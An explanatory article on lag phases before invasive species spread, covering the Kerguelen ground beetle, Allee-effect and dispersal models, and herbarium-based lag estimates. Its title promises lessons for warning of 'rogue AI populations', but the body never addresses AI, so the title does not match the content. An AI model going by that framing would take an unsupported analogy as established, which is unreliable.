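# Lag phases before invasive species spread, and what they imply for warning of rogue AI populations

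## What a lag phase is and what could cause one

An introduced species is one that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, to a region outside its native range. Some multiply and spread soon after they arrive, while others stay rare or local for years, in some accounts for more than a century, and then spread fast. Ecologists call this delay a lag phase. They disagree about how often apparent lags are real and what ends them.

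The ground beetle *Merizodus soledadinus*, which cannot fly, went through a lag phase on the Kerguelen Islands, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is native to southern South America and the Falkland Islands. The entomologist René Jeannel first found it on Kerguelen in February 1939, around the abandoned farm buildings of Port-Couvreux. He reported more than a thousand beetles there but found none when he searched other parts of the archipelago. The beetle probably reached a second stretch of coast around 1970. It turned up at the islands' research station in 1999, and a survey in 2005–2007 found it along almost the whole shore of the Golfe du Morbihan, a large bay, and for the first time inland. In *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island*, Lebouvier, Lambret and colleagues (2020) reconstructed this history from older publications and more than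 2,000 new field records.

Nobody saw the beetle land, so the length of its lag depends on an inferred arrival date. Jeannel first suspected a sealing ship that called in 1799, but a beetle that had arrived then should have spread further, so he settled on building work at the farm in 1927–28. Lebouvier and colleagues checked the shipping records and found that the 1927 ship had loaded its animals in South Africa and had not been near the beetle's native range. Another ship, the *Jacques*, spent about a month in the Falklands in 1913 and took on some 1,600 sheep, very likely with fodder cut from a grass in which the beetle lives. It unloaded the surviving sheep and the leftover fodder at Port-Couvreux that August. They found no record of any other ship from the beetle's native range landing there between 1893 and 1939.

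If that is right, the beetle had been on Kerguelen for about 26 years when Jeannel found it still confined to its landing site. The evidence is circumstantial, but it shows that Jeannel's reasoning could be wrong, because a small range points to a recent arrival only if species begin to spread at once.

### The stages of an invasion

*Invasion stages*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, lists four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. A species must overcome a barrier to reach each one. Introduction means arrival in the new region, so a tree that has not yet escaped from a botanical garden has already been introduced. Establishment follows when the species survives, reproduces and forms a self-sustaining population. Botanists usually call such a plant naturalized, whether or not it goes on to spread widely.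 They call a plant casual if it grows wild and occasionally reproduces but would disappear without fresh introductions, as UC Weed Science's *Lag times in plant invasions* explains.

Spread is the growth of the range a species occupies. Seeds or animals that reach a new place add to that range only if they also breed there, as Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025) stress in *The spread of non‐native species*. According to the same review, ecologists have no widely accepted threshold at which a species counts as spreading.

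A lag can fall at several points along this path. A tree species may grow in parks for a century before it seeds itself, which is a delay between introduction and establishment. The Kerguelen beetle had clearly established by 1939, and its delay came between establishment and spread. *Lag times and exotic species* (Crooks, 2005) also finds lags in arrival and in impact. A lag in impact occurs when a species lives in a region for a long time before it harms other species there.

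A population's numbers and its range can also lag separately. *Population growth lags in introduced species* (Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2021) treats slow population growth and slow spread as two types of lag that are easy to confuse. Jeannel's beetles were already dense around the farm in 1939, so their range was lagging but their local numbers were not. Nobody had counted the beetles, so we don't know whether their numbers had lagged earlier.

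These choices matter when comparing published figures. According to *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation* (Brändle and Brandl, 2012), most researchers measure the lag from when a plant first grows wild as a casual to when exponential spread begins. Others measure it from introduction to the first record in the wild. The second period ends roughly where the first begins, so the two do not overlap. The same species could correctly be given a lag of 150 years by one definition and 20 by the other.

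### Inherent and prolonged lags

The usual framework for lags comes from *Lag times in population explosions of invasive species*, a 1999 book chapter by the biologists Jeffrey Crooks and Michael Soulé. Hawks's *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?* summarizes the chapter with long extracts. The chapter's central distinction is between inherent and prolonged lags.

An inherent lag is the slow-looking start of any population that grows exponentially. Suppose ten animals arrive and their number doubles every two years. There are 320 after ten years and about 10,000 after twenty, although the growth rate per animal stays the same. An exponential curve has no point where it suddenly turns upward. It only seems to have one on a graph, and stretching the vertical axis moves that point. Maps can mislead in a similar way, because when the edge of a range advances at a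 constant speed, the area of the range grows with the square of time.

In a prolonged lag, a population stays small, or its range does not expand, for longer than steady exponential growth at its later rate would explain. Something must therefore have changed to end the delay, and Crooks looks for that change either in the invader or in its environment.

Telling the two apart requires estimating how fast the population should have grown and comparing that with how fast it actually grew. Kelly and colleagues point out that most studies that mention prolonged lags have never made this comparison. It requires a known starting date, the number of founders and a believable growth rate, and all three are often missing for accidental introductions. The Kerguelen record gives a probable date but not the number of beetles that came ashore.

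### Candidate causes

A small population may grow slowly because of the Allee effect, in which growth per individual falls when individuals are few or far apart, for example because mates are hard to find. If the effect is strong, the population shrinks when it is below a size called the Allee threshold.

A lag could also occur because the founders are poorly suited to the new place and their descendants have to adapt before they can spread. Small populations have difficulty adapting because few useful mutations arise in them and random genetic change can outweigh natural selection. Crooks and Soulé wrote that selection begins to outweigh random change at about one thousand individuals. They also admitted that, as of 1999, researchers had shown such adaptation to be important in essentially no invasions.

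Admixture is a quicker route because it doesn't require new mutations. When individuals from separate source populations interbreed, their offspring can carry combinations of genes that neither population had. Hawks gives the example of Cuban lizards in Florida and the Caribbean, where repeated introductions added genetic variation to small founding populations.

A lag phase may end because the invader's surroundings change, even if the invader does not. According to Kelly and colleagues, heath banksia, a fire-adapted Australian shrub, remained scarce in South Africa for more than 40 years until several fires caused a sudden increase. An invader may also need another species before it can spread. Figs depend on particular wasps for pollination, so a fig tree planted far from its wasp can grow for decades without producing a seedling.

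Sometimes a lag ends just because the species reaches a better habitat or gains a faster means of spreading. Cut-leaved teasel, a European weed, reached New York State before 1900, but in 1913 botanists still knew it only from Albany. Late in the twentieth century it spread through much of the Midwest, and Crooks and Soulé report that it got there along the interstate highways.

Finally, the apparent delay may come from how the species was recorded. A detection lag is the time between a species' arrival and its first record. The Mediterranean fruit fly may have lived in California for more than 50 years before anyone discovered it in 1975, and *From trickle to flood*, a paper on the state's tropical fruit flies, argues that such populations can persist at levels too low to detect. Missing the arrival makes the measured lag too short, while missing the first years of spread makes it too long.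 A burst of collecting can also make a species appear to spread suddenly, since more searching turns up more specimens of almost everything.

Several of these causes may act on one species, and they are hard to separate afterwards, as in the beetle's case. Lebouvier and colleagues favour Allee effects as part of the explanation. A female carries only 3 to 12 mature eggs, the young take months to develop, and early beetles may have struggled to find mates. But by 1939 there were more than a thousand beetles around one farm, where finding a mate was very likely easy. Small groups that later reached new sites also did well quickly. On one islet, Île Guillou, a few adults probably arrived in the summer of 1997, and by the following summer the native flies they eat were declining.

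That may not be evidence against a strong Allee effect, because the later colonists had a milder climate and human help. Warmer winters in the early 1990s meant 20 to 30 fewer freezing days a year on Kerguelen. After the beetle reached the research station, people very likely carried some to a field hut more than 20 km from the nearest known population. The distribution in 1939 would have been the same whether the cause was an Allee effect among the few beetles that wandered out of Port-Couvreux, the colder climate or a lack of transport.

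### Kowarik's woody plants

Long lags became famous mainly through the work of the German plant ecologist Ingo Kowarik. In 1995 he estimated how long introduced woody plants had taken to escape from cultivation in Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg. The average was 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* (Daehler 2009) cites these averages among the estimates behind the common belief that plant invasions start with lags of 50 years or more. *Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz?* ("Are non-native plant species a problem for nature conservation?", Kowarik 1995) gives a mean of 147 years for 184 species.

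Kowarik measured the time between a species' first cultivation and its escape. He took the cultivation dates from planting lists and the escape dates from floras, which are published catalogues of a region's wild plants, and sometimes from unpublished field data. A species could count as escaped without ever becoming established. Of the 182 introduced woody species that had begun to spread in Berlin since 1780, 16% had died out again, 53% still occurred but had not established, and only 12% had established in near-natural vegetation. The averages therefore measure how long a garden plant took to seed itself somewhere. Many readers will instead take a lag of 170 years to mean that an established wild population existed for that long before it spread rapidly.

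Daehler lists further weaknesses. The true date of introduction is sometimes unknown, a plant can grow wild for a long time before a botanist records it, and decades may pass between one flora and the next. Many early plantings were also in cities and gardens, far from any habitat the species could have invaded.

The mean lag also depends on which species are in the sample. It includes only species that have escaped, and Kowarik counts 210 escaped species in the region, compared with about 3,150 introduced woody species in cultivation across Germany. Brändle and Brandl, who reanalysed 53 of his species, add that a recently introduced plant can only have a short lag. Lags among those 53 species range from 29 years for black cherry to 415 for peach. A tree first planted in 1850 could not have had a lag close to 415 years, so the mean depends partly on when gardeners imported each species.

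None of this means the delays are imaginary. Kowarik noticed that first escapes clustered in the second halves of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and he proposed two triggers. One was wartime destruction, which opened up ground with few competing plants but can explain only the later wave. The other was warming, both from the changing climate since the middle of the nineteenth century and from the growing city, which would fit the many warmth-loving species among the escapes. He wrote that it might be only a matter of time before species such as the foxglove tree, *Paulownia tomentosa*, spread in Berlin as well, and he reported in a footnote that the city's first self-sown one was found against a house wall in the Friedrichstrasse on 7 October 1995.

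### Why the cause matters

If a lag is only the slow start of exponential growth, early counts are enough to estimate the growth rate and, from that, when the species will become a problem.

Past counts don't help predict when a lag will end if it ends with a trigger. Forty years of counts of the South African banksia would have shown a scarce shrub, and extrapolating from them would have predicted that it would stay scarce, because the counts held no information about when the next large fire would come. Counts can't predict the arrival of a new road, a pollinating wasp or a second shipment from another source population either.

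Allee effects are hard to place in this scheme. Crooks and Soulé discuss them alongside environmental causes of prolonged lags, but Hawks says the lag could also be called intrinsic, because the rule linking growth to density never changes. A forecast is therefore possible in principle if the forecaster knows the rule, but anyone who assumes that a sparse population will keep growing at its current rate will get the forecast wrong.

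If a lag appears only because records are poor, the species may have been spreading steadily without anyone noticing. In that case, there was no trigger to look for.

People who manage invasions usually have to act before they know which of these they are facing. Larkin (2012) notes that eradication is most feasible during the lag, when it is often unclear whether the species is harmless. In 1939 Jeannel found the beetles only around one abandoned farm on Kerguelen. Lebouvier and colleagues now consider it impracticable to control or eradicate them.

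## Mathematical models of a slow start

An inherent lag follows directly from the formula for steady growth, N(t) = N0·e^(rt). Here N0 is the number of founders, t is the time in years and r is the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per individual per year. Suppose people notice the species once it reaches some number Nd. Setting N(t) equal to Nd and solving for t gives the length of the wait:

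t = ln(Nd/N0) / r

If a species starts with 10 founders, grows at a constant rate of 0.2 a year and goes unnoticed until it numbers 100,000, it will be noticed after ln(10,000)/0.2, or about 46 years. The population doubles every 3.5 years throughout. It reaches 1,000 after 23 years and 10,000 after about 35, so nine-tenths of the growth happens in the last quarter of the period.

The growth rate matters far more than the number of founders or the population size at detection, because those two affect the wait only through the logarithm of their ratio. Halving r from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the wait to 92 years. With r at 0.2, starting with 100 founders instead of 10 shortens the wait by only 11.5 years, as does a survey good enough to find the species at 10,000. If growth continues at that rate after discovery, the population reaches a million 11.5 years later.

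The gypsy moth, a forest pest now usually called the spongy moth, went unnoticed in North America for about 12 years after its accidental introduction. Liebhold and Tobin (2008), in *Population Ecology of Insect Invasions and Their Management*, suggest that some such delays may simply be the time a founding population needs to grow large enough to detect.

No population grows exponentially forever. The usual correction is the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where dN/dt is the rate at which the population changes and K is the carrying capacity, the number the habitat can support. The correction hardly affects the lag. If K is a million, a population of 1,000 grows only 0.1% more slowly than the exponential formula predicts. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) points out a more serious problem. In models of this kind, growth per individual is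 highest when the population is sparsest, which rules out any Allee effect.

### Growth with a threshold

A strong Allee effect adds one more factor to the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

The first part, rN, is exponential growth. The factor (1 − N/K) is close to 1 in a small population and falls to zero as the habitat fills. The new factor, (N/A − 1), is negative when N is below A and positive when N is above it, so A is the Allee threshold. A population of exactly A stays the same size, but any small disturbance sends it up towards K or down to zero. The meaning of r also changes. If K is large, r is the growth rate per head of a population of 2A, and a population close to zero shrinks at the same rate per head.

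With r = 0.2, A = 50 and K so large that its factor stays close to 1, a population of 51 grows at 0.2 × (51/50 − 1), or 0.004 per head a year, which adds about one individual every five years. The population takes about 16 years to grow from 51 to 100, then only about 3 years to grow from 100 to 1,000. At a constant 0.2 per head a year, the first step would take about 3 years and the second nearly 12.

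The final burst is partly an artefact of the equation. At 1,000 individuals, growth per head has reached 3.8 a year, and without a carrying capacity the population would become infinite about three months later. In a more realistic equation, growth per head would level off. *Population Dynamics with Threshold Effects Give Rise to a Diverse Family* (Fadai and Simpson, 2020) shows that there are many such equations. The slow start is more dependable, because any model with a threshold has near-zero growth just above that threshold.

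A population that is going to die out can change just as slowly at first. In the same example, 51 founders grow to 53 after five years and 58 after ten, while 49 founders shrink to 47 and then 43. A field count of a rare insect could easily be wrong by more than these differences.

This limits what a strong Allee effect can explain. Below the threshold the population declines, and well above it the population grows quickly, from 60 founders to 100 individuals in 5.5 years. A long lag therefore requires a founding group just over the threshold, and there is no obvious reason for many introductions to start that way.

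A weak Allee effect can produce a lag without such a coincidence. Growth per head is lower at low density but stays positive, so there is no threshold below which the population shrinks. Suppose, crudely, that a population grows at 0.02 a year until it reaches 50 and at 0.2 a year after that. Ten founders would need 80 years to reach 50, compared with 8 years at the higher rate.

The threshold can also fall. A population of 45 animals would slowly die out below a threshold of 50. If better habitat lowered the threshold to 40, the population would start to grow and reach 100 about eight years later. Adaptation could have the same effect.

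Pest managers try to raise the threshold by releasing sterile insects or disrupting mating in other ways. Liebhold and Tobin explain that a female is then less likely to find a fertile male, so the population needs more insects to survive. They also use the threshold to explain why one or two aerial treatments have often eradicated sparse gypsy moth populations, even though each treatment kills at most 95% of the insects. If the survivors are below the threshold, the population dies out without further treatment.

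*Allee effects in biological invasions* (2005), by Taylor and Hastings, is the main review of this subject. Taylor and Hastings found extensive theory but only some field evidence to support it. They concluded that Allee effects lengthen lags, slow spread and make establishment less likely. In practice, the lower chance of establishment makes the longer lags harder to observe, because a population that fails to establish leaves no lag to measure.

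### Chance extinction and chance crossings

The equations so far always give the same result from the same starting point, but chance matters a great deal when a population is small. Ecologists distinguish two kinds of chance. Demographic stochasticity is chance variation in individual births and deaths. Environmental stochasticity is variation in conditions that affect the whole population at once, such as a hard winter.

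Random variation in births and deaths can wipe out a population even without an Allee effect. In the simplest model of this, if individuals live for one year and produce 1.2 offspring on average, r is 0.2. The probability that the population eventually dies out is then 83% with a single founder and (1/1.2)^10, or about 16%, with ten.

This kind of luck tends to shorten the lag among populations that survive, so it does not explain long lags. Surviving populations founded by one individual are, on average, about six times as large as the exponential formula predicts, because those that started badly have died out. This puts the survivors about nine years of growth ahead of the prediction.

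Environmental variation lowers a population's long-run growth because growth factors multiply from year to year. A population that grows by half in a good year and shrinks by 40% in a bad one ends the two years at 90% of its original size, even though its arithmetic mean growth factor is 1.05. The geometric mean, here about 0.95, gives the long-run growth rate. *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014), a mathematical study of Allee effects in varying environments, classifies an Allee effect as strong if the geometric mean of growth at low density is below one. By that standard, fluctuations can turn a weak Allee effect into a strong one, for example when a predator's feeding response varies over time.

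Fluctuations also make the threshold less sharp. In simulations from *Pushed beyond the brink*, the probability of persistence rises along an S-shaped curve as the starting density increases, so some populations that start slightly below A survive and some that start slightly above it die out.

If newcomers keep arriving, even a population far below the threshold can cross it by chance. Be'er, Assaf and Meerson (2015), in *Colonization of a territory by a stochastic population*, calculated how long this takes. In their model, individuals arrive at a low, steady rate and each has the same risk of dying. The birth rate per individual is close to zero in a small population and levels off in a large one. In one simulation, two individuals arrived per average lifetime, the threshold was about 26 and the habitat could hold about 2,400. The population stayed around two for a very long time, until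 an unusual run of births and arrivals took it over the threshold. Chance then had little effect on its climb to the level the habitat could hold.

For the values in that simulation, the formula derived by Be'er and colleagues gives a mean wait of several thousand average lifetimes for such a crossing. Halving the rate of arrival makes the mean dozens of times longer, and it also grows exponentially with the size of the threshold. A species therefore needs a low threshold or a steady supply of newcomers to have a lag of only decades in this way.

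Once the population has settled at its low level, the probability of a crossing in the coming year does not depend on how long the population has been there. A long quiet period is therefore not evidence that a crossing has become more or less likely.

Such a species is still casual, not naturalized, so the model describes a lag between introduction and establishment. It does not apply to an isolated population that has been breeding successfully in one place for decades.

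A species may also arrive repeatedly without ever establishing. Port inspectors in the United States intercepted the European spruce bark beetle 286 times between 1985 and 2001, and suitable trees are plentiful, yet the species has never established in North America. Liebhold and Tobin think this is because the beetles can colonize a living tree only by attacking in large numbers and overwhelming its defences. This is a plausible case of a high threshold, though nobody knows how many beetles got past the inspectors.

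### Fronts that advance, stall or accelerate

A model of a lag in range has to include movement as well as growth. The standard model combines population growth with diffusion, the gradual scattering of individuals that move at random. Without an Allee effect, the edge of the range settles to a constant speed of 2√(rD), where D measures how fast individuals scatter. With r = 0.2 a year and D = 5 km² a year, the edge advances 2 km a year.

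An Allee effect slows the advance. Individuals at the edge are so sparse that they die faster than they reproduce, and the edge moves forward only if enough migrants arrive from the dense population behind it to make up for the loss. In *Allee Effects, Invasion Pinning, and Species' Borders*, Keitt, Lewis and Holt (2001) use a growth curve of the same shape as the Allee equation above, but scaled to K instead of A. In uniform habitat, the speed is √(2rD) × (1/2 − a), where a is the threshold as a fraction of the carrying capacity. The edge slows as a increases, stops when a is one half, and retreats when a is larger. Keitt and colleagues consider a permanent halt unlikely in nature because a would have to be exactly one half.

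A spreading population halts much more easily in patchy habitat. Keitt and colleagues model a row of identical patches. In each unit of time, a fraction d of the individuals in a patch moves to each neighbouring patch. An empty patch at the edge of the range has one occupied neighbour, so it receives at most dK newcomers per unit of time. The Allee effect removes newcomers at a rate that depends on how many are present and peaks somewhere between zero and the threshold A. If dK is smaller than this peak rate, the newcomers can never build up past A. The edge of the range then stays where it is, an effect physicists call pinning, even though individuals keep arriving in suitable habitat beyond it.

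A population lags before it spreads when migration is only just strong enough to carry it into empty patches. Keitt and colleagues simulated a row of occupied patches with gaps of different widths. A gap of one patch filled, and a gap of three stayed empty permanently. A gap of two also filled, but numbers there stayed below the threshold for a long time before suddenly rising to the carrying capacity. The delay comes from a bottleneck at one density, where arrivals exceed losses by so little that the population grows very slowly. Once past it, the population can grow freely, even though nothing in its surroundings has changed.

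The same thing can happen across a whole landscape. Keitt and colleagues modelled a grid with occupied patches scattered at random and migration just too low for a front to advance. When less than about a tenth of the patches were occupied, the pattern did not change. Above that fraction, empty patches had enough occupied neighbours to be colonised, and the species spread over the entire grid. An introduced pest could therefore seem harmless through many small introductions that don't spread, until one more raises the occupied fraction past the threshold.

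This result comes from an idealized grid, and the figure of a tenth applies only to the growth and movement rates in that simulation. Invasions can also halt in models without a grid. *Invasions in heterogeneous habitats in the presence of advection* (2012) models continuous space with alternating good and bad stretches. In that model, an invasion with an Allee effect stops once the bad stretches reach a critical length, however long the good ones are. Without the Allee effect, the invasion's speed levels off as the stretches get longer.

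A temporary change in conditions can also permanently enlarge a population's range. If a few productive years raise the carrying capacity everywhere, a pinned population may spread into new patches. When conditions return to normal, it can become pinned again with a larger range than before. Someone who mapped the species before and after would see a sudden expansion between two quiet periods, and might find no difference in the habitat to explain it.

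Rare long-distance movement has the opposite effect. A truck carrying egg masses or a storm carrying seeds can start a colony far ahead of the main range. The colony expands in every direction and sends out more colonists. According to Liebhold and Tobin, Argentine ants spread about three times as fast where colonies formed by long jumps as where the ants moved only short distances.

Whether spread accelerates depends on how quickly jumps become rarer with distance. Suppose numbers grow as e^(rt) and each individual makes one jump. If the fraction of jumps longer than x falls off exponentially, as e^(−x/L), the furthest jump is likely to be about L·r·t, which increases by the same amount each year. If the fraction falls off more slowly, as 1/x², the furthest jump grows as e^(rt/2), so with r = 0.2 its length doubles about every seven years. With distributions of this second kind, which ecologists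 call fat-tailed, the range does not expand at a constant speed. Its early expansion will look slow compared with what follows, even if the growth rate and the way the species travels stay the same.

Long jumps and Allee effects can also act together, because individuals that land far ahead of the main population are few and isolated. In records from North America, the gypsy moth's range expands in pulses every three or four years. According to the explanation Liebhold and Tobin report, most distant colonies die out because they are below the Allee threshold. The population near the edge sends out enough moths to found lasting colonies only when it is large, and the range then jumps forward.

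A tendency to disperse can also make it harder for a new population to establish. Emigrants leave a small, isolated colony and no immigrants replace them, so a species that disperses readily may have more trouble staying above its threshold.

### What a model can establish

Models like these show that a mechanism is enough to produce a lag, but not that it caused a particular species' lag, because different mechanisms can produce much the same curve.

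Martignoni and Kolodny (2024), in *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk*, propose that an introduced animal may stay rare until it picks up useful gut microbes from native relatives. In their model, two species compete, and an introduced individual can acquire the microbes by chance through contact with a native or with another introduced individual that already has them. In one scenario, the newcomers begin as a small population alongside the natives. The microbes then let them reach higher numbers or compete better, and they partly or wholly displace the natives. If the transfer happens late, the lag is long. But the model assumes that the microbes are beneficial, so the simulations cannot establish whether any real invasion worked this way.

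Models can show that a proposed cause is unnecessary. If ten beetles came ashore on Kerguelen in 1913, steady growth of about 0.18 a year would have produced a thousand by 1939, roughly the number that Jeannel reported. Ten is a guess, but it and the growth rate are both modest, and together they account for the numbers at the farm without any Allee effect.

The beetle's small range is harder to interpret. A pinned front would explain why Jeannel found none elsewhere, but so would an ordinary front moving slowly because the insect is flightless. At 30 metres a year, such a front would have covered less than a kilometre in 26 years. Keitt and colleagues similarly warn that when an invasion stops, it is premature to blame competitors, predators or poor habitat beyond the edge without an experiment or other direct evidence. To distinguish the possibilities on Kerguelen, someone would have had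 to measure how far the beetles walked and how growth per beetle changed with density while the population was still small. Ecologists have since measured both for a few other species.

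## Dated specimens and the problem of uneven collecting

For most introduced species, nobody measured population growth or spread in the early years. The remaining evidence is scattered specimens in museums and herbaria (collections of pressed, dried plants), usually labelled with a date, a place and the collector's name. Most published figures for how common lags are among plants, and how long they last, come from these labels.

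### From labels to a lag

An ecologist takes all the dated specimens of one species from one region, removes duplicates and plots the running total against the year. If the species lagged, the total rises slowly for some decades and then steeply. The ecologist fits one line to the slow part and another line or curve to the fast part, trying every possible year for the join, and keeps the year that gives the smallest total error. The lag is the time from the first specimen to that year. The ecologist then uses a statistical test to check whether two segments fit better than one by enough to justify the break.

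Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, developed a version of this method that many later researchers copied. They represented the lag as a straight line, because specimens should accumulate at a constant rate if the population and the search effort don't change. They also adjusted each year's count for the number of specimens of all alien plants collected that year. Nearly all of the 105 New Zealand weeds they studied had a lag. The average was 20 to 30 years, and only 4% of the species had lags longer than 40 years. Lags might be longer in other countries, according to Enviweb's summary of the study, because New Zealand's weeds are mostly herbs and many of them arrived only in the last 150 years.

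Larkin (2012), in *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, applied the method to Wisconsin and the area around southern Lake Michigan. He analyzed 257 series, each containing at least 15 records of one species in one region. He found lags in 197 of them, ranging from 3 to 140 years, with a mean of 47.

The first specimen gives only the latest possible date of arrival. The label on Australia's first specimen of American sea rocket, a beach plant, records that people had already known the plant in the wild there for 20 years. In South Africa, the first specimen of the grass *Nassella trichotoma* dates from 1952, but farmers knew the plant before 1930. Larkin estimated a lag of only 7 years for Siberian elm in northern Wisconsin. He thought this improbable for a long-lived tree and attributed it to a delay in detecting the species.

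Written reports can move the estimated start of a lag earlier. According to Botany One's *New Modelling Reveals Opportunities to Blunt Plant Invasions*, in 2022 M. Ni found longer lags than some recent studies had, and suggested that those studies had left out early reports in the literature.

### Why running totals mislead

A running total of specimens curves upward even if the species' growth rate never changes. Suppose a species grows at a constant rate of 0.05 a year and botanists collect it in proportion to its numbers. If they have about 6 specimens after 40 years, they will have 19 after 60, 54 after 80 and 147 after 100. The plot looks like half a century of dormancy followed by sudden rapid growth, but this is only an inherent lag. Larkin compared a two-segment fit with a single straight line, and two segments will fit this curve far better. His search could in principle have put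 the break in the first year, but the method could easily assign a long lag to a steadily growing species.

Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens (2015) explain in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases* that the statistical method is also wrong for this kind of data. Each running total includes all earlier specimens, so if botanists happened to collect three extra in 1920, every later total is three too high. The errors are therefore not independent, and they grow over time, but the fitting method assumes independent errors of constant size. As a result, researchers place too much confidence in the fit and probably find too many breaks.

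The curve that fitted best in about 70% of the New Zealand series requires the collection rate to jump as soon as the lag ends and later fall to zero. This would be a strange way to collect. A species that has just begun to spread is still rare, so botanists should find only slightly more of it at first. They are also unlikely to stop collecting a plant altogether once it is common.

Rising collecting effort also makes a species appear to spread. In Australia, the numbers of collectors and specimens both grew enormously between the early nineteenth century and the late twentieth. If collecting of all plants doubles every 20 years, a species' running total of specimens will curve upward even if its population never changes. Aikio and colleagues and Larkin both tried to correct for this, but dividing by the total for all alien plants can't correct for a change in attention to one species, as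 when people go looking for a plant because it has become known as a pest.

Gaps early in the record also cause problems. In all of the very long New Zealand lags that Hyndman and colleagues could not confirm, a single early specimen was followed by decades with none. A flat line fits such a gap perfectly because there are no data to contradict it. The first plant may also have died out, in which case the next specimen belongs to a new introduction.

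### Modelling the yearly count

Hyndman and colleagues replaced the running total with a model of the number of specimens collected each year:

n(t) ~ Poisson(N(t)·e^(f(t)))

Here n(t) is the number of specimens of the species in year t, N(t) is the number of specimens of all alien plants that year, and e^(f(t)) is the species' expected share of them. The Poisson distribution describes how much a count varies by chance around its expected value. If the share stays at 1%, a year with 200 alien specimens should include about 2 of this species and a year with 2,000 should include about 20, so the count can rise tenfold even if the species isn't spreading.

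A lag in this model is an initial period when the share stays constant, followed by a rise. The software fits versions with different numbers and positions of breaks, which are points where the slope of f(t) can change. It keeps the version with the best Akaike score, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The species counts as lagged if that version has at least one break and the share rises after the first one.

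When Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data this way, the proportion of series with a lag fell from at least 95% to 28% in New Zealand and from 77% to 40% in the Midwest. The proportions fell further, to 12% and 25%, when they treated every year without a specimen as missing data, because such a year may only mean that no botanist visited the right place. If a species made up 1% of alien plants, botanists who gathered 30 alien plants in a year would miss it about three times in four. But leaving out every empty year discards the evidence that a species was rare, so 12% and 25% are probably too low.

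Whether a species shows a lag can depend on how years without records are treated. Yorkshire fog, a pasture grass, has only 50 records from New Zealand's South Island, with more than six decades in which nobody collected it. It has a lag of 92 years if the empty years are counted as zeros, but no significant lag if they are left out.

Even when a species has many records, a lag in the model doesn't necessarily mean that the species wasn't spreading. European sea rocket has 603 Australian records, and the model estimates that its lag ended in 1949, 52 years after the first specimen. During those years, botanists collected it in Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria. It was spreading along the south coast, but its share of the specimens stayed low.

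The other 60% or 72% of series do not necessarily show species that spread at once. As Hyndman and colleagues describe the model, its first segment is always flat, so it cannot represent a share that rises steadily from the first year. A species classed as having no lag is one whose share never detectably rose after a flat start. It may have stayed rare, or it may have spread from the beginning at the same pace as other alien plants, which could itself mean expanding, since Larkin found that alien species made up a growing proportion of all specimens in the Midwest. There may also be too few specimens to tell, and Hyndman and colleagues warn that their tests would miss many short lags for this reason.

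The model can also report a lag where there was none. It may give a short lag to a species that grew steadily from the start, and Hyndman and colleagues acknowledge that very slow expansion can produce a "phantom" lag. Three of the Midwestern lags were much less than a year long.

In *Lag times and invasion dynamics of established and emerging weeds*, Osunkoya, Lock and colleagues (2021) cite the criticism of running totals but still fitted broken lines to them for weeds in Queensland, Australia. They counted how many squares of about 50 by 50 km each species had reached, decade by decade, and found lags in 54 of 91 species. They also compared each weed's records with those of common native plants of similar form. A rise in the weed's records relative to the native plants' suggests real expansion, because better coverage should affect both groups equally. They used this corrected curve to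 measure rates and bursts of spread, but took the lags from the uncorrected running totals.

In their table of species, 41 of the 54 breaks fall between 1970 and 1998. Collecting in Queensland picked up after 1930 and peaked in the 1990s, so rising effort could have produced much of this clustering, although a real burst of invasions in those decades would look the same. The species without lags were also mostly recent arrivals, first collected in 1965 on average, compared with 1928 for the others. With one data point per decade, a plant first collected in the 1990s has at most three points, too few to show a break.

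### Nine regions compared

Mesgaran later worked on a much larger application of the yearly model, *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024). The researchers analysed 5,711 series covering 3,505 naturalized species in nine regions: Australia, the two main islands of New Zealand, Madagascar, South Africa, Japan, Great Britain, Ireland and the United States. They found lags in 1,998 series (35%), averaging about 40 years. The share of series with a lag ranged from 24% on New Zealand's North Island to 40% in the United States.

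| Plants | Analysis | Series with a lag | Mean length of those lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand weeds | Aikio and colleagues, running totals | at least 95% | 20–30 years |
| New Zealand weeds | Hyndman and colleagues, yearly counts | 28% of 191 | 25 years |
| Upper Midwest | Larkin, running totals | 77% of 257 | 47 years |
| Upper Midwest | Hyndman and colleagues, yearly counts | 40% of 257 | 33 years |
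| Queensland weeds | Osunkoya and colleagues, running totals | 59% of 91 | 46 years |
| Nine regions | Robeck and colleagues, yearly counts | 35% of 5,711 | 40 years |

Much of the difference between these rows comes from the method. With the same specimens, changing the method cut the share by more than two-thirds in New Zealand and by almost half in the Midwest. About a third is the best available estimate for naturalized plants, but it applies only to plants that botanists have collected fairly often. Robeck and colleagues began with 12,538 series and kept fewer than half, those with at least 15 usable records. Species that are still rare are the most likely to be excluded, and included species that have not yet begun to spread count as having no lag.

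The extreme values are less reliable than the average. The longest lag, 320 years, is for the sycamore maple in Britain, first recorded in 1613. Few people were recording wild plants in the seventeenth century, so the early records can't show whether the tree was spreading. Australia's longest lag is 221 years, for *Nassella trichotoma*, first recorded in 1770. The grass is South American, and the first British settlement in Australia came 18 years after that record, so the date or the identification is probably wrong.

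In the United States the longest lag is 177 years, for English plantain, first recorded in 1822. Million Trees' *Flawed Data* (2024), a critique on a blog that defends non-native plants, objects that plantain reached the New World soon after Europeans did and spread quickly. The blog is partisan, but the objection is plausible because the model identifies a lag by a constant share of specimens, whether or not the species was rare. A weed that was already common by 1850 would show a lag ending in 1999 if its share had stayed level until then.

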